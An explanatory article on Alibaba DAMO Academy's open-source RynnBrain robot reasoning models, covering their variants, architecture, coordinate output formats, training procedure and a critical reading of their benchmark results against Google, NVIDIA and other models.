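# RynnBrain, the open-source robotics foundation model from Alibaba's DAMO Academy

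## What Alibaba released in February 2026, and what such a model does in a robot

RynnBrain is a family of open AI models for robots. The DAMO Academy, a research institute of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced it on 10 February 2026 and published seven models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Each model takes in images or video from the robot's point of view and a question or instruction in words. It answers in text, which can include positions in the picture, such as a box around a cup, a point on a handle, or a path along which to move something. DAMO intends the models as the "brain" of a robot, the part that works out what is where and what to do next. Other software handles most of the movement of the joints and motors.

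### The seven models

Alibaba released the whole series at once and claimed record results on 16 benchmarks, Caixin reported in *Alibaba Unveils Robot ‘Brain,’ Raising Stakes in Embodied AI Race* (2026). Sources differ slightly on the day. The log on Alibaba DAMO Academy's model page *RynnBrain-Nav-8B* (2026) dates the release of the weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, to 2 February. In *Alibaba Launches RynnBrain*, Outlook Business followed a Bloomberg report and put the release on a Monday, which would be 9 February. The technical report, *RynnBrain* by Dang, Guo and colleagues (2026), is dated 17 February.

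The hosting company Featherless lists RynnBrain-8B under the Apache 2.0 licence (*RynnBrain-8B*, 2026). The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the weights, including commercially, as long as they pass on the licence text and copyright notices.

| Model | Starting point | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B | General |
| RynnBrain-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | General |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | General |
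| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Spatial reasoning |
| RynnBrain-Plan-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Planning how to handle objects |
| RynnBrain-Plan-30B-A3B | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Planning how to handle objects |
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Navigation |

The numbers in the model names are parameter counts in billions. Parameters are the adjustable values in a neural network. The 30B-A3B model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token (a fragment of a word or a small piece of an image). About 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time, so it needs roughly as much computation as a much smaller model, but the computer must still hold all 30 billion in memory.

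DAMO made the three general models by taking three sizes of Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's general-purpose model for images, video and text, and training each further on about 20 million samples, most of them related to robots. The specialised models then went through a second, narrower round of training.

Alibaba's documents differ on the number of specialised variants. Crystal Liu, in the company's announcement, and Dang and colleagues, on their project page at launch, name three: Plan, Nav and CoP. In the technical report a week later, Dang and colleagues add a fourth, RynnBrain-VLA, a version of the 2B model that controls a robot arm directly. They write that all their model checkpoints are public, but DAMO's list of downloads does not include RynnBrain-VLA. Four of the seven published models are specialised because Plan comes in two sizes. Alibaba DAMO Academy's later page *RynnBrain-4B* lists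 eight models, still without RynnBrain-VLA. Anyone who wants a first-generation model of that kind has to start from RynnBrain-2B and supply the robot recordings.

DAMO released a successor, RynnBrain 1.1, on 16 July 2026, according to Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain1.1-2B*. It comes in three sizes, the largest with 122 billion parameters, and is built on the newer Qwen3.5.

Alibaba set up the DAMO Academy (Discovery, Adventure, Momentum and Outlook) in October 2017 and planned to invest 100 billion yuan over three years, according to China Banking News. *Alibaba's move this time focuses on embodied intelligence* (Huang, 2026) describes several reorganisations over three years that left the academy with two broad directions. The first is computing, including work on the open RISC-V processor design. The second covers medical AI, video technology and a few other fields, including "embodied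 intelligence", or AI that perceives and acts through a physical body. Zhao Deli, who heads the embodied intelligence laboratory, co-wrote the RynnBrain report. A separate Alibaba unit, Tongyi Lab, develops its own robot models, as Wency Chen reported in the South China Morning Post.

### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone tells a robot with a camera and one arm: "put the apple in the bowl."

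A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video and text as input and answers in text. Given a robot's camera image and an instruction to put an apple in a bowl, it might reply that the apple is to the left of the kettle and that the robot should pick it up. Even if this answer is correct, it can't control the robot's motors. They require commands that specify where to move the arm, how to turn the wrist and when to close the gripper, and these commands must be updated many times before the apple is in the bowl.

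A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes much the same input as a VLM, but its output is robot movement. In principle, it can do the whole job alone. However, its training examples are largely recordings of robots in motion, often made by people steering the arms by hand. Good recordings are scarce, and Huang gives this as the reason VLAs have so much trouble in surroundings that differ from those in their training. Dang and colleagues add that models trained mainly on such data tend to lose the broad knowledge that a VLM has picked up from all kinds of text and images.

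RynnBrain belongs to a third type, the embodied foundation model, which is a VLM trained further to perceive, locate and plan for many kinds of robots. It still answers in text, so it needs a separate controller, which may be a VLA, to move the robot. In DAMO's intended setup, the apple task goes roughly like this. RynnBrain receives the instruction and the video so far, then writes the next step, "pick up the apple", and attaches a box around the apple and a point at which to grip it. The controller turns this step into movement, using new camera images as it goes. Once the gripper holds the apple, RynnBrain receives the latest images and writes "place it in the bowl", with points marking the free space inside the bowl, and the controller moves the arm again.

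In DAMO's RynnBrain-VLA, the controller receives the image from the start of the task, the step with its coordinates written as text, the current views from three cameras, and the current state of the arm. It then produces a short sequence of movements, and the cycle repeats. Because the coordinates specify a location in an image, the controller does not need to work out which of several red objects is the apple.

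One advantage of the split is that the upper model is not tied to a particular body. The instruction "Pick up the apple", with a box and a point, means the same for a six-joint arm as for a seven-joint one, so in principle an engineer can replace the controller and keep the upper model. The disadvantage is that the controller carries out the upper model's mistakes. If the upper model marks the wrong bowl, even a good controller will put the apple there. Either layer can therefore cause a trial to fail, and a success rate for the whole robot does not by itself show which one was at fault.

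Two of the variants go beyond planning to control movement. RynnBrain-VLA moves an arm, and RynnBrain-Nav navigates a building by choosing among four commands (forward, left, right and stop). Dang and colleagues present this further training of the general model for narrower tasks as the second main use of RynnBrain, beside planning for other software. The two uses call for different evidence. For planning, tests have to show that a separate controller can carry out the steps RynnBrain produces, and for further training, they have to show that it yields a better specialist than plain Qwen3-VL would with the same data.

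### Why a general model falls short

Qwen3-VL can already answer questions about a photograph of a kitchen and return boxes and points. The argument for training it further is that few of the pictures general models learn from resemble the view from a robot's camera, which swings about at working height while a gripper blocks half the scene. *RynnEC* (Dang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), from an earlier DAMO project, points out that mainstream models learn from huge collections of internet images.

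The RynnBrain report then lists three weaknesses of earlier robot brains, which already had some special training. A general VLM faces the same problems with less of that training.

Models' understanding of first-person views has been narrow because developers trained them on only a few types of task or input. Besides naming the apple, which is the easy part, the robot may have to count the apples, read a label, or judge whether it can reach the bowl from where it stands. A task can depend on small details. In an example from the RynnEC paper, a robot decorating a window must count the panes to know how many stickers it needs.

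Earlier models have also tended to reason about space from still images. Suppose the bowl is on a sideboard, and the robot has since turned towards the table with the apple on it. The bowl is no longer in view, so a model that works from the current image alone can only guess where it is. RynnBrain takes in the video so far and can mark the bowl in the earlier frame where it was visible. Video also helps with distances. To estimate how far a teddy bear is from a pillow, another of the RynnEC examples, a model needs a sense of scale that it can only build up over the whole video.

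The press coverage called this ability memory. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba (阿里巴巴) DAMO Academy Releases RynnBrain Embodied AI Model*, gives the example of a robot that interrupts one task to do another and then resumes the first where it stopped. The memory consists of earlier frames, and in the planning variant earlier exchanges, that remain in the model's input, so it goes back only as far as that input does. A mark in an old frame shows which bowl is meant and what stands next to it, but to drive there the robot must still work out where its camera was when it took the picture.

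The last weakness is planning in words alone, which according to Dang and colleagues leads to invented objects and to steps that conflict with physical constraints. The sentence "place the apple in the bowl" is the same whether the table holds one bowl, two or none. If there are two bowls, having to include a position in the plan forces the model to choose one. If there is no bowl, the model may still produce a wrong point, but before the arm moves, a person or a program can check a point against the picture more easily than a sentence.

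### Earlier robot brains

Google, NVIDIA and developers in China had built separate reasoning models for robots before RynnBrain. In March 2025 Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defined "embodied reasoning" as a VLM's ability to tie objects and spatial concepts to the real world and combine these signals for use in robotics. Google first showed that its general model, Gemini 2.0, could control robots without any training on robot movements, either by writing program code or by following a handful of demonstrations included in its input. By October Google had settled on the same division as in the apple example. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, with a VLA that moves the robot. Alibaba named two rivals at RynnBrain's launch, most prominently Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The other was Cosmos-Reason2 from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Dang and colleagues ran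 an 8B version of it for their own comparisons.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory, released RoboBrain 2.0 in July 2025. The *RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes training in stages, from basic learning about space and time, through robot-specific material, to step-by-step reasoning. Dang and colleagues credit the model with uniting understanding, localisation and planning in a single VLM, so that combination was not new in February 2026. They claim that RynnBrain adds a broader range of first-person skills, localisation across a whole video, and plans with the positions written into them.

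RynnBrain followed RynnEC, a model that DAMO researchers developed in 2025 with colleagues from Hupan Lab and Zhejiang University. The team filmed 20,832 videos in more than 200 homes and used other AI models to outline the objects in them and to generate questions and answers. They then trained RynnEC, which is based on the general video model VideoLLaMA3. A user could outline an object in a video and ask what it was made of or how far it was from the door, and RynnEC could also give an outline as its answer. Zhang writes that RynnBrain brought spatio-temporal memory and spatial reasoning to robotics "for the first time", but this is hard to reconcile with RynnEC, which already answered spatial questions that required a whole video, including questions about the past.

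Unlike RynnBrain, RynnEC was not trained to plan. Its training tasks were describing objects, answering questions and drawing outlines. It also needed two extra components, one to take in outlines and one to draw them. RynnBrain has neither and keeps the design of Qwen3-VL. It writes positions as numbers within its ordinary text output, so a single sentence can contain both a step of a plan and the place where that step should happen.

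## How RynnBrain takes in video and writes out positions

RynnBrain has three parts. A vision encoder turns pictures into lists of numbers, a projector converts those lists into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. All three come from Qwen3-VL. For the general models, Dang and colleagues changed only the weights and the formats the model uses to write positions.

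### From video frames to tokens

Suppose a robot has filmed a room for 16 seconds when it is asked to push the drawer of a nightstand, one of the sample requests in the RynnBrain report. In DAMO's tests, the software keeps two frames per second of video, so it would send 32 frames to the vision encoder.

The encoder is SigLIP-2, an image network from Google that Qwen's developers trained further to handle pictures of varying size and shape. It divides each frame into small squares and computes a list of numbers representing what is visible in each one. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the larger models in the series use an encoder with 400 million parameters, and the 2B and 4B models use one with 300 million. RynnBrain-2B therefore has a smaller encoder than the 8B and 30B models.

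The projector is a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of squares into a single token. This cuts the number of visual tokens to a quarter and avoids much of the computation. In a still image, each remaining token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 1,920 by 1,080 picture still becomes about 2,000 tokens, compared with fewer than ten words in the request about the drawer.

The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the request as one sequence. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token can draw on everything earlier in the sequence, including a frame from 15 seconds ago. In the nightstand example from Dang and colleagues, the answer is frame number 2 and the point (630, 602), between tags that mark an affordance point, the spot where one acts on an object.

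### DeepStack and Interleaved MRoPE

Two techniques from Qwen3-VL affect how much detail reaches the language model and how well it can tell places and times apart.

The first, DeepStack, helps retain fine detail. An encoder's early layers tend to respond to edges and textures and its late layers to whole objects, and some fine detail is lost along the way. In a simpler design, the language model receives only the last layer's output. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three different levels of the encoder and converts each set with its own projector. It then adds the resulting numbers to the language model's internal values at the visual tokens' positions in its first three layers, so the sequence does not get longer.

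The idea comes from *DeepStack* (2024), which drew the extra information from sharper versions of the same picture instead of from other layers. One model took in 2,880 visual tokens in the space of 576, and the method improved results on benchmarks that require reading text in charts and documents.

The second technique, Interleaved MRoPE, encodes each token's position. Language models of this kind group the numbers that represent a token into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle equal to the token's position multiplied by a speed specific to that pair. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, which depends on how far apart the tokens are.

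The model needs both fast and slow pairs to place a token precisely and over long distances. A pair that turns by one radian per frame is nearly back where it started after six frames, so on its own it hardly separates frame 1 from frame 7. A pair that turns by a thousandth of a radian per frame takes more than 6,000 frames to complete a full turn, but its angle barely changes from one frame to the next.

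A visual token has three positions: one in time, one along the frame's height and one along its width. Earlier Qwen models split the pairs into three blocks, one for each position, so each position got a different range of speeds. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* links this arrangement to worse results on long videos. The interleaved version assigns pairs to time, height and width in turn, so each gets pairs from across the whole range of speeds.

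Qwen3-VL also inserts the time as text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. RynnBrain's answers refer to frames by number instead. At two frames a second, frame 20 is ten seconds into the video.

### Coordinates from 0 to 1,000

Every coordinate RynnBrain writes is a whole number from 0 to 1,000. The first number of a pair runs from the left edge of the picture to the right, the second from top to bottom, whatever the size of the picture. To convert a pixel position, one divides by the width or height and multiplies by 1,000. For a pixel 960 across and 270 down in a frame of 1,920 by 1,080:

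x = 960 ÷ 1,920 × 1,000 = 500

y = 270 ÷ 1,080 × 1,000 = 250

A controller has to convert the model's coordinates back into pixels. In a frame of the same size, the point on the nightstand, (630, 602), is the pixel 1,210 across and 650 down. One unit on the scale equals 1.92 pixels horizontally and 1.08 vertically, so rounding shifts a point by at most one pixel.

The format depends on what the position describes. These examples come from the overview by Dang and colleagues:

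| Type | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Find something warm to wear on a chair | `<object> <frame1> (805, 95), (1000, 560) </object>` |
| Area | Mark free space on a toilet lid | `<area> <frame1> (890, 371), (890, 370) </area>` |
| Affordance | Push the drawer of the nightstand | `<affordance> <frame2> (630, 602) </affordance>` |
| Trajectory | Move a blue box from the bed to a drawer | `<trajectory> <frame2> (714, 800), (721, 775), (735, 725), (999, 540) </trajectory>` |

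For an object, the two points are the top left and bottom right corners of a box around it. An area is a region that is not an object, and the model marks it with points inside it, without an outline. The two points on the toilet lid are one unit apart, so they would indicate one free spot to a controller but not how far the free space extends. A trajectory lists up to ten points in the order the object should pass through them, and its frame number identifies the frame where the movement starts. For a grasp, the model gives the four corners of a tilted rectangle, which specify the gripper's position, angle and width.

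The model writes from left to right, so putting the frame number first makes it choose a key frame, the one in which to mark the position, before it writes the coordinates. If the nightstand is out of view in that frame, any coordinates will be wrong. When the input is a single image, the model omits the frame number.

Users have to specify the format they want. In Alibaba DAMO Academy's sample code for RynnBrain 1.1, the prompt contains a question about which appliance can heat food quickly, followed by the range of the numbers, the order of the corners and the tags. Users can also include the same notation in their questions. For example, they can give a box from frame 0 and ask what the object inside it is made of, or give two boxes from different frames and ask which object is higher.

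All these positions are 2D image coordinates. A point on a drawer doesn't include the drawer's distance from the camera, so the controller has to get depth from another source, such as a depth camera. *RynnBrain* didn't provide this depth information, but *RynnBrain 1.1* added 3D boxes for its two smaller models.

Dang and colleagues write that they "introduce discrete coordinate tokens", in contrast to models that treat positions as free text. The tokens use a scale from 0 to 1,000, which Qwen3-VL already used for boxes and points. Qwen3-VL's developers chose this scale because the results hold up better across different picture sizes and are easier for other software to use. RynnBrain adds tagged formats with frame numbers, further types of position such as trajectories, and the training samples that go with them.

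### Why a position becomes a classification problem

Words and coordinates form a single sequence of tokens, so one training objective covers both. For each sample, the training software gives the model the visual input and the request, then checks how much probability the model assigns to each correct next token. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

L = − Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, V, Θ)

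Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the correct answer, V is the visual input and Θ is the set of model parameters. A correct token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

RynnBrain predicts positions by classification, the same task as predicting the next word, so it needs no extra output. It gives a probability to every entry in a fixed list of tokens and selects one. This is true whether the software treats 630 as one token or as the digits 6, 3 and 0. Regression, a more obvious method, would add an output that produces a number such as 629.7, and training would penalise that number's distance from the right value.

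Classification helps when there are two plausible answers. Suppose two identical bowls stand at 300 and 700 on the horizontal scale and the instruction fits both. Under a squared-error penalty, regression minimizes its average error by answering 500, a point on the empty table between them. A classifier can give each bowl's position a probability of one half and then write one of the two positions.

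The drawback is that the loss doesn't account for whether a wrong token moves the point by a pixel or by half the picture. If the software splits numbers into digits and the right answer is 500, then 499 has all three digits wrong. The model has to learn from many examples that the two numbers are close.

In most of their tests, Dang and colleagues have the model write the most probable token every time. On some benchmarks that involve pointing, including RoboSpatial and ShareRobot, they got better results by drawing tokens at random, weighted strongly towards the most probable ones. With that setting, the same request can produce slightly different points each time.

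### How far back the memory goes

The "spatio-temporal memory" that Alibaba describes is only what remains in the model's input. The model has no separate store for saving information, and its weights do not change while the robot works. Dang and colleagues list "memory modules" among the parts that future robot systems will probably have alongside a brain like RynnBrain.

RynnBrain's test settings use two frames per second and a maximum of 512 frames, so the memory covers 256 seconds, a little over four minutes. If a video is longer, the software takes 512 frames at equal intervals, which widens the gaps between them. The settings also limit the whole video to 24,576 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. With 512 frames, each frame gets 48 patches, which could be arranged, for example, eight across and six down to make an image of 256 by 192 pixels.

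| Length of video | Frames | Time between frames | Patches per frame | Largest frame size (4:3 picture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | 32 | 0.5 seconds | 768 | 1,024 × 768 |
| 64 seconds | 128 | 0.5 seconds | 192 | 512 × 384 |
| 256 seconds | 512 | 0.5 seconds | 48 | 256 × 192 |
| 30 minutes | 512 | 3.5 seconds | 48 | 256 × 192 |

Small objects are the first to lose detail when frames are shrunk. For example, a drawer handle might be 40 pixels wide in the view of a 640-by-480-pixel camera. In a 16-second video it keeps its full width, but in a four-minute video it shrinks to 16 pixels, half the width of a patch, and small print on a label is probably illegible. The coordinates still run from 0 to 1,000, so they look as precise as before, but the frame is now only 256 pixels wide, so each pixel spans about four units and each patch 125.

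Pointing accurately requires detail, so Dang and colleagues enlarged small pictures to at least 1,024 patches for two single-image pointing benchmarks, RefSpatial and ShareRobot. That is more than 20 times what a frame gets in a four-minute video. An engineer could partly work around the lower detail in long videos by sending the whole video to find the right frame, then sending that frame alone at full size and asking for the exact point.

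In long tasks, the gaps between frames matter more. If a robot opens a drawer, drops in a key and closes the drawer within three seconds, a video sampled at one frame every 3.5 seconds may not show the key in the drawer, and the model then can't give a good answer to a later question about it. Similarly, if the robot in Zhang's report is interrupted for half an hour, the software must thin out the frames from the first job or discard some of them. An engineer who wants the robot to remember where it left the key the day before has to build a separate store of frames and feed the right ones back in.

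The four-minute limit comes from the test settings, and the network can take longer videos. Qwen's developers trained Qwen3-VL on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens, more than ten times the number of patches in DAMO's video budget. But longer sequences need more memory and time per answer, and a robot in the middle of a task cannot wait long. When Dang and colleagues trained RynnBrain-CoP and RynnBrain-Nav, they allowed up to 2,048 frames, about 17 minutes of video, but limited the sequence to 16,384 tokens, so a video that used all the frames would have had at most eight tokens per frame.

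### The training procedure

DAMO began with the "Instruct" versions of Qwen3-VL, which could already follow requests and answer without a long stretch of written reasoning first. It then trained all three parts together, with settings that differed by size:

| Model | Learning rate, language model | Learning rate, vision encoder | Samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-2B | 0.000005 | 0.000001 | 512 |
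| RynnBrain-8B | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 1,024 |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 1,024 |

The learning rate determines how far each step moves the weights. It rose gradually to the value in the table over the first 3% of training. One pass through DAMO's roughly 20 million samples takes about 39,000 steps for the 2B model and half as many for the others. The rates are low even for DAMO, which later trained the language models of RynnBrain-CoP and RynnBrain-Nav at five and ten times the rate for RynnBrain-8B. Small steps make a model less likely to lose what it already knows, which would suit DAMO's aim of keeping Qwen3-VL's general abilities. Dang and colleagues say only that they adjusted the settings for each model size after pilot experiments on part of the data.

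DAMO's training software is called RynnScale. Alibaba Cloud described it as proprietary at the launch, but Dang and colleagues have open-sourced their training and inference code. The model page for RynnBrain 1.1 refers readers to RynnScale for the details of pretraining.

Much of the engineering deals with the uneven length of the training samples. One may consist of a single picture and a point, another of a long video and a detailed description. Many processors work on different samples in parallel, and all must finish a step before any can start the next, so if one gets several long videos, the others sit idle.

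To avoid this, the software first estimates each sample's length from the picture sizes and the amount of text. It pools the samples for the next step, sorts them from longest to shortest, and assigns each in turn to the processor with the smallest total so far. For example, if two processors share samples of 9,000, 5,000, 4,000 and 1,000 tokens, this greedy method puts the 9,000 on one, the 5,000 and 4,000 on the other, and the 1,000 on either, for totals of 10,000 and 9,000. Putting the two longest samples on one processor and the rest on the other would give totals of 14,000 and 5,000. The method does not always find the best split, but it is fast enough to run while the software loads the next data.

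Balancing by length has a side effect: processors no longer hold the same number of samples or tokens. The usual loss averages over all tokens in the step, so before computing it each processor would have to ask the others how many tokens they have. Dang and colleagues avoid the exchange by averaging within each sample first, and then across samples:

L = (1/b) Σⱼ (1/sⱼ) Σₖ lⱼₖ

Here b is the number of samples in the step, which is available to every processor in advance; sⱼ is the number of tokens in sample j that count toward the loss; and lⱼₖ is the loss for token k of that sample. The team found that the load balancing and the new loss together doubled training efficiency.

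The change also gives more weight to short answers, such as the points and boxes that a robot's controller needs. In a training step with two samples, a 10-token point and a 490-token video description, the point makes up 2% of the total weight if all tokens count equally. With the per-sample loss, it makes up half, and each of its tokens counts 49 times as much as a token of the description.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a switch from a per-sample loss to one that uses the square root of the length, to balance text against images and video. If this means that a sample's weight grows with the square root of its length, the point in the example would get about an eighth of the total. RynnBrain's training went back to the per-sample weighting that the developers of its base model had given up. Dang and colleagues justify this choice by saying that it reduces communication between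 processors.

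## Scores on public benchmarks against Google, NVIDIA and other models

At the launch, DAMO claimed that RynnBrain had set records on 16 open benchmarks for embodied AI and had outperformed Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models. The scores DAMO published a week later, in February, support part of the claim. RynnBrain beats Cosmos-Reason2 on nearly every public test, but the tables have no scores for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. On half of the public robot-related tests, at least one other model did better than every version of RynnBrain.

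### The claim of 16 records

The launch coverage does not list the 16 benchmarks. The Chinese news site Huanqiu named only types of test, such as first-person question answering, spatial reasoning and trajectory prediction, and Zhang gave a similar list. The project page by Dang and colleagues shows the results as images of tables and does not mark which benchmarks make up the 16. In Alibaba's English announcement, Liu left out the number and claimed only that RynnBrain was "competitive with" the two rivals.

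The technical report covers 28 benchmarks, of which 20 are embodied and 8 test general image and video understanding. DAMO built six of the embodied benchmarks, and the other 14 are public. If RynnBrain set records on 16 embodied benchmarks, at least two of them would have to be DAMO's own tests or tests that the team left out of the report.

The number of records also depends on which models are compared. Dang and colleagues split the models into two tables by size. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters, a RynnBrain model has the best score, without a tie, on 17 of the 20 embodied tests. Among all the models in both tables, including those from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a RynnBrain model does so on 10, so neither comparison gives 16 records.

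### The two rivals

Google offers Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the reasoning model in its pair of robot models, as an online service and has not released its weights or disclosed its size. Developers can send it pictures and questions but can't retrain it or run it on a robot's computer.

Cosmos-Reason2 is more similar to RynnBrain. NVIDIA publishes its weights in sizes of 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Both 8B models started from Qwen3-VL-8B, so comparing them largely shows the effect of the training that NVIDIA and DAMO added. NVIDIA designed Cosmos-Reason2 to write out its reasoning before it answers, while the general RynnBrain models answer directly.

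### What the tests ask

VSI-Bench tests a model on the layout of a room it has seen in a video. Dang and colleagues print several sample questions of this type. One is how far the door is from the telephone (3.5 metres), and another is where the telephone would be for someone standing by the window and facing the keyboard (to the front right). Numerical answers earn partial credit, with a tenth of a point for each of ten limits on relative error that they meet, from 50% down to 5%. If the right answer is 3.5 metres and the model answers 3.0, the error is 14%, which meets eight of the limits and earns 0.8.

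MindCube and MMSI use a few still pictures instead of video. In a typical question, the model is given two views of the same scene and has to identify which way the camera moved between them, for example diagonally forward and to the right. No single picture contains the answer, so the model has to work out how the views fit together.

ERQA is Google's own benchmark, with 400 multiple-choice questions about situations a robot might face. One question might be which of several paths drawn on a picture would bring a gripper to a handle. The questions cover many kinds of reasoning, so training a model on one kind, such as estimating distances, helps less than it does on VSI-Bench.

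In one part of RoboSpatial, the model points to positions, such as several spots in the empty space to the left of a vacuum cleaner. In the other, it answers yes-or-no questions about where things are. RefSpatial-Bench consists entirely of pointing tasks. Its descriptions depend on relations between objects, as in "the cup between the kettle and the second plate", so the model must use those relations to find the right cup.

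In the two grasp tests, Cornell-Grasp and VMRD-Grasp, a model must predict a tilted rectangle marking where to grasp an object in a picture. VMRD's pictures contain several objects, which often overlap.

Of the other six public tests, EgoTaskQA has multiple-choice questions about videos of household tasks, and Open-X VQA has them about pictures from robot recordings. QAEgo4D has questions about earlier moments in a first-person video, such as where the camera wearer put a steel container. EgoTextVQA requires reading, for example to tell which brand of sponge to use. The last two tests are from ShareRobot, one for affordance points and one for trajectories. The trajectory score measures the distance from a reference path, so lower is better.

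### The scores

The table gives the February results on the 14 public embodied tests. The last column comes from DAMO's July report, *RynnBrain 1.1*, because the February tables left out Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

| Test | RynnBrain-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | RynnBrain-30B | Qwen3-VL-30B | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 71.0 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 74.5 | 65.8 | 48.8 | 45.8 |
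| MMSI | 39.6 | 31.3 | 29.6 | 39.5 | 21.1 | 49.2 | – |
| ERQA | 46.8 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 43.0 | 70.5 | 54.8 |
| RoboSpatial | 73.1 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 70.0 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 62.6 |
| EgoTaskQA | 72.5 | 55.7 | 57.8 | 78.9 | 64.2 | 68.4 | – |
| EgoTextVQA (indoor) | 31.6 | 26.5 | 38.9 | 34.6 | 41.3 | 45.5 | – |
| Open-X VQA | 74.0 | 55.0 | 59.8 | 83.4 | 76.8 | 56.0 | – |
| QAEgo4D | 43.9 | 46.9 | 44.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 42.1 | – |
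| MindCube | 56.6 | 43.9 | 36.0 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 70.8 | 54.7 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 33.1 | 53.4 | 59.2 | 53.1 | 65.5 | 48.5 |
| ShareRobot, affordance | 44.7 | 37.1 | 37.0 | 43.2 | 47.2 | 26.9 | – |
| ShareRobot, trajectory (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.29 | – |
| Cornell-Grasp | 26.6 | 18.1 | 21.2 | 33.6 | 29.9 | 33.2 | – |
| VMRD-Grasp | 14.1 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 14.5 | 8.0 | 10.9 | – |

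### Against Cosmos-Reason2

RynnBrain-8B scores higher than Cosmos-Reason2-8B on 13 of the 14 tests and lower on QAEgo4D. It leads by more than ten points on six of them, and its largest lead is 26 points, on RefSpatial-Bench. Three of the leads are too narrow to mean much: 0.01 on ShareRobot trajectories, 0.4 points on VMRD-Grasp, and 0.8 points on ERQA, which is three questions out of 400.

DAMO ran Cosmos-Reason2 on all 14 tests, so the result depends on how well DAMO's set-up suited NVIDIA's model. Several of the prompts that Dang and colleagues list, including those for ERQA and EgoTaskQA, require the model to answer directly with the letter of an option. That leaves little room for the written reasoning Cosmos-Reason2 was built to produce, and the team does not say whether it allowed any. Cosmos-Reason2 also scores 20 points below Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was built from, on RefSpatial-Bench.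 NVIDIA's training may have weakened its pointing, or the model may have needed a different prompt. RynnBrain's leads on VSI-Bench, EgoTaskQA and Open-X VQA, each of at least 16 points, would probably remain with a different prompt, though DAMO also trained RynnBrain on material from some of the same collections as the tests, including EgoTaskQA.

### Against Google's models

*RynnBrain 1.1* reports scores for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on only five of the 14 tests, and DAMO has published no comparison for the other nine. RynnBrain-30B leads on four of the five, by about 29 points on VSI-Bench, 11 on RefSpatial-Bench, 9 on MindCube and 7 on RoboSpatial. It trails by 8.5 points on ERQA. RynnBrain-8B leads and trails on the same tests, but its lead on MindCube is only about two points. The claim to have overtaken Google's robot model is therefore right for four of the five tests that can be compared.

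The July report also splits RoboSpatial into its two parts, and the lead there turns out to come from pointing:

| Model | Pointing | Yes or no | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-8B | 60.1 | 80.0 | 73.1 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 31.1 | 79.3 | 62.6 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 24.6 | 76.3 | 59.0 |

All three models perform about equally well on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations, but RynnBrain is much better at turning those judgements into positions, which is what a controller needs.

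Google's general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Pro, scores higher than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on four of these five tests, including ERQA (70.5 against 54.8) and MindCube (70.8 against 54.7). RynnBrain-30B beats Gemini 3 Pro on eight of the 14 public tests, though its lead on Cornell-Grasp is only 0.4 points. It loses on MMSI, ERQA, EgoTextVQA, MindCube, RefSpatial-Bench and ShareRobot trajectories.

RynnBrain trails by the most on ERQA, where RynnBrain-30B answers 46.25% of the 400 questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 60.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude is poor at pointing, however, and scores only 15.1 on RefSpatial-Bench. Embodied pretraining raised ERQA scores over Qwen3-VL by only two points for the 8B model and just over three for the 30B model. A robot that has to judge what will happen if it pulls the lower box out of a stack may need more general reasoning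 than RynnBrain's training provides.

RynnBrain-30B does better against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It scores higher on 13 of the 14 tests, including ERQA, where it leads by a point. The exception is EgoTextVQA.

Huanqiu also reported that the 30B model, with 3 billion parameters active, outperforms 72B models. The February tables include one model of that size, Pelican-VL-72B, which was also trained for robots. RynnBrain-30B beats it on 13 tests. Some of this advantage comes from Qwen, since the unmodified Qwen3-VL-30B already beats Pelican-VL-72B on nine tests.

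### Against the base model

Comparing RynnBrain with Qwen3-VL, its base model, shows more directly what DAMO's training added. RynnBrain-8B beats the Qwen3-VL model it was built on in 12 of the 14 public embodied tests, and RynnBrain-30B beats its own base in 11 and ties in one. The gains are largest on spatial questions. Scores on MindCube rise by about 21 points for the 8B model and 24 for the 30B, and scores on RoboSpatial rise by about 15 for both. The smallest RynnBrain model, with 2 billion parameters, beats the four times larger Qwen3-VL-8B on nine of the 14 tests, including VSI-Bench, where it scores 70.5 against 60.3.

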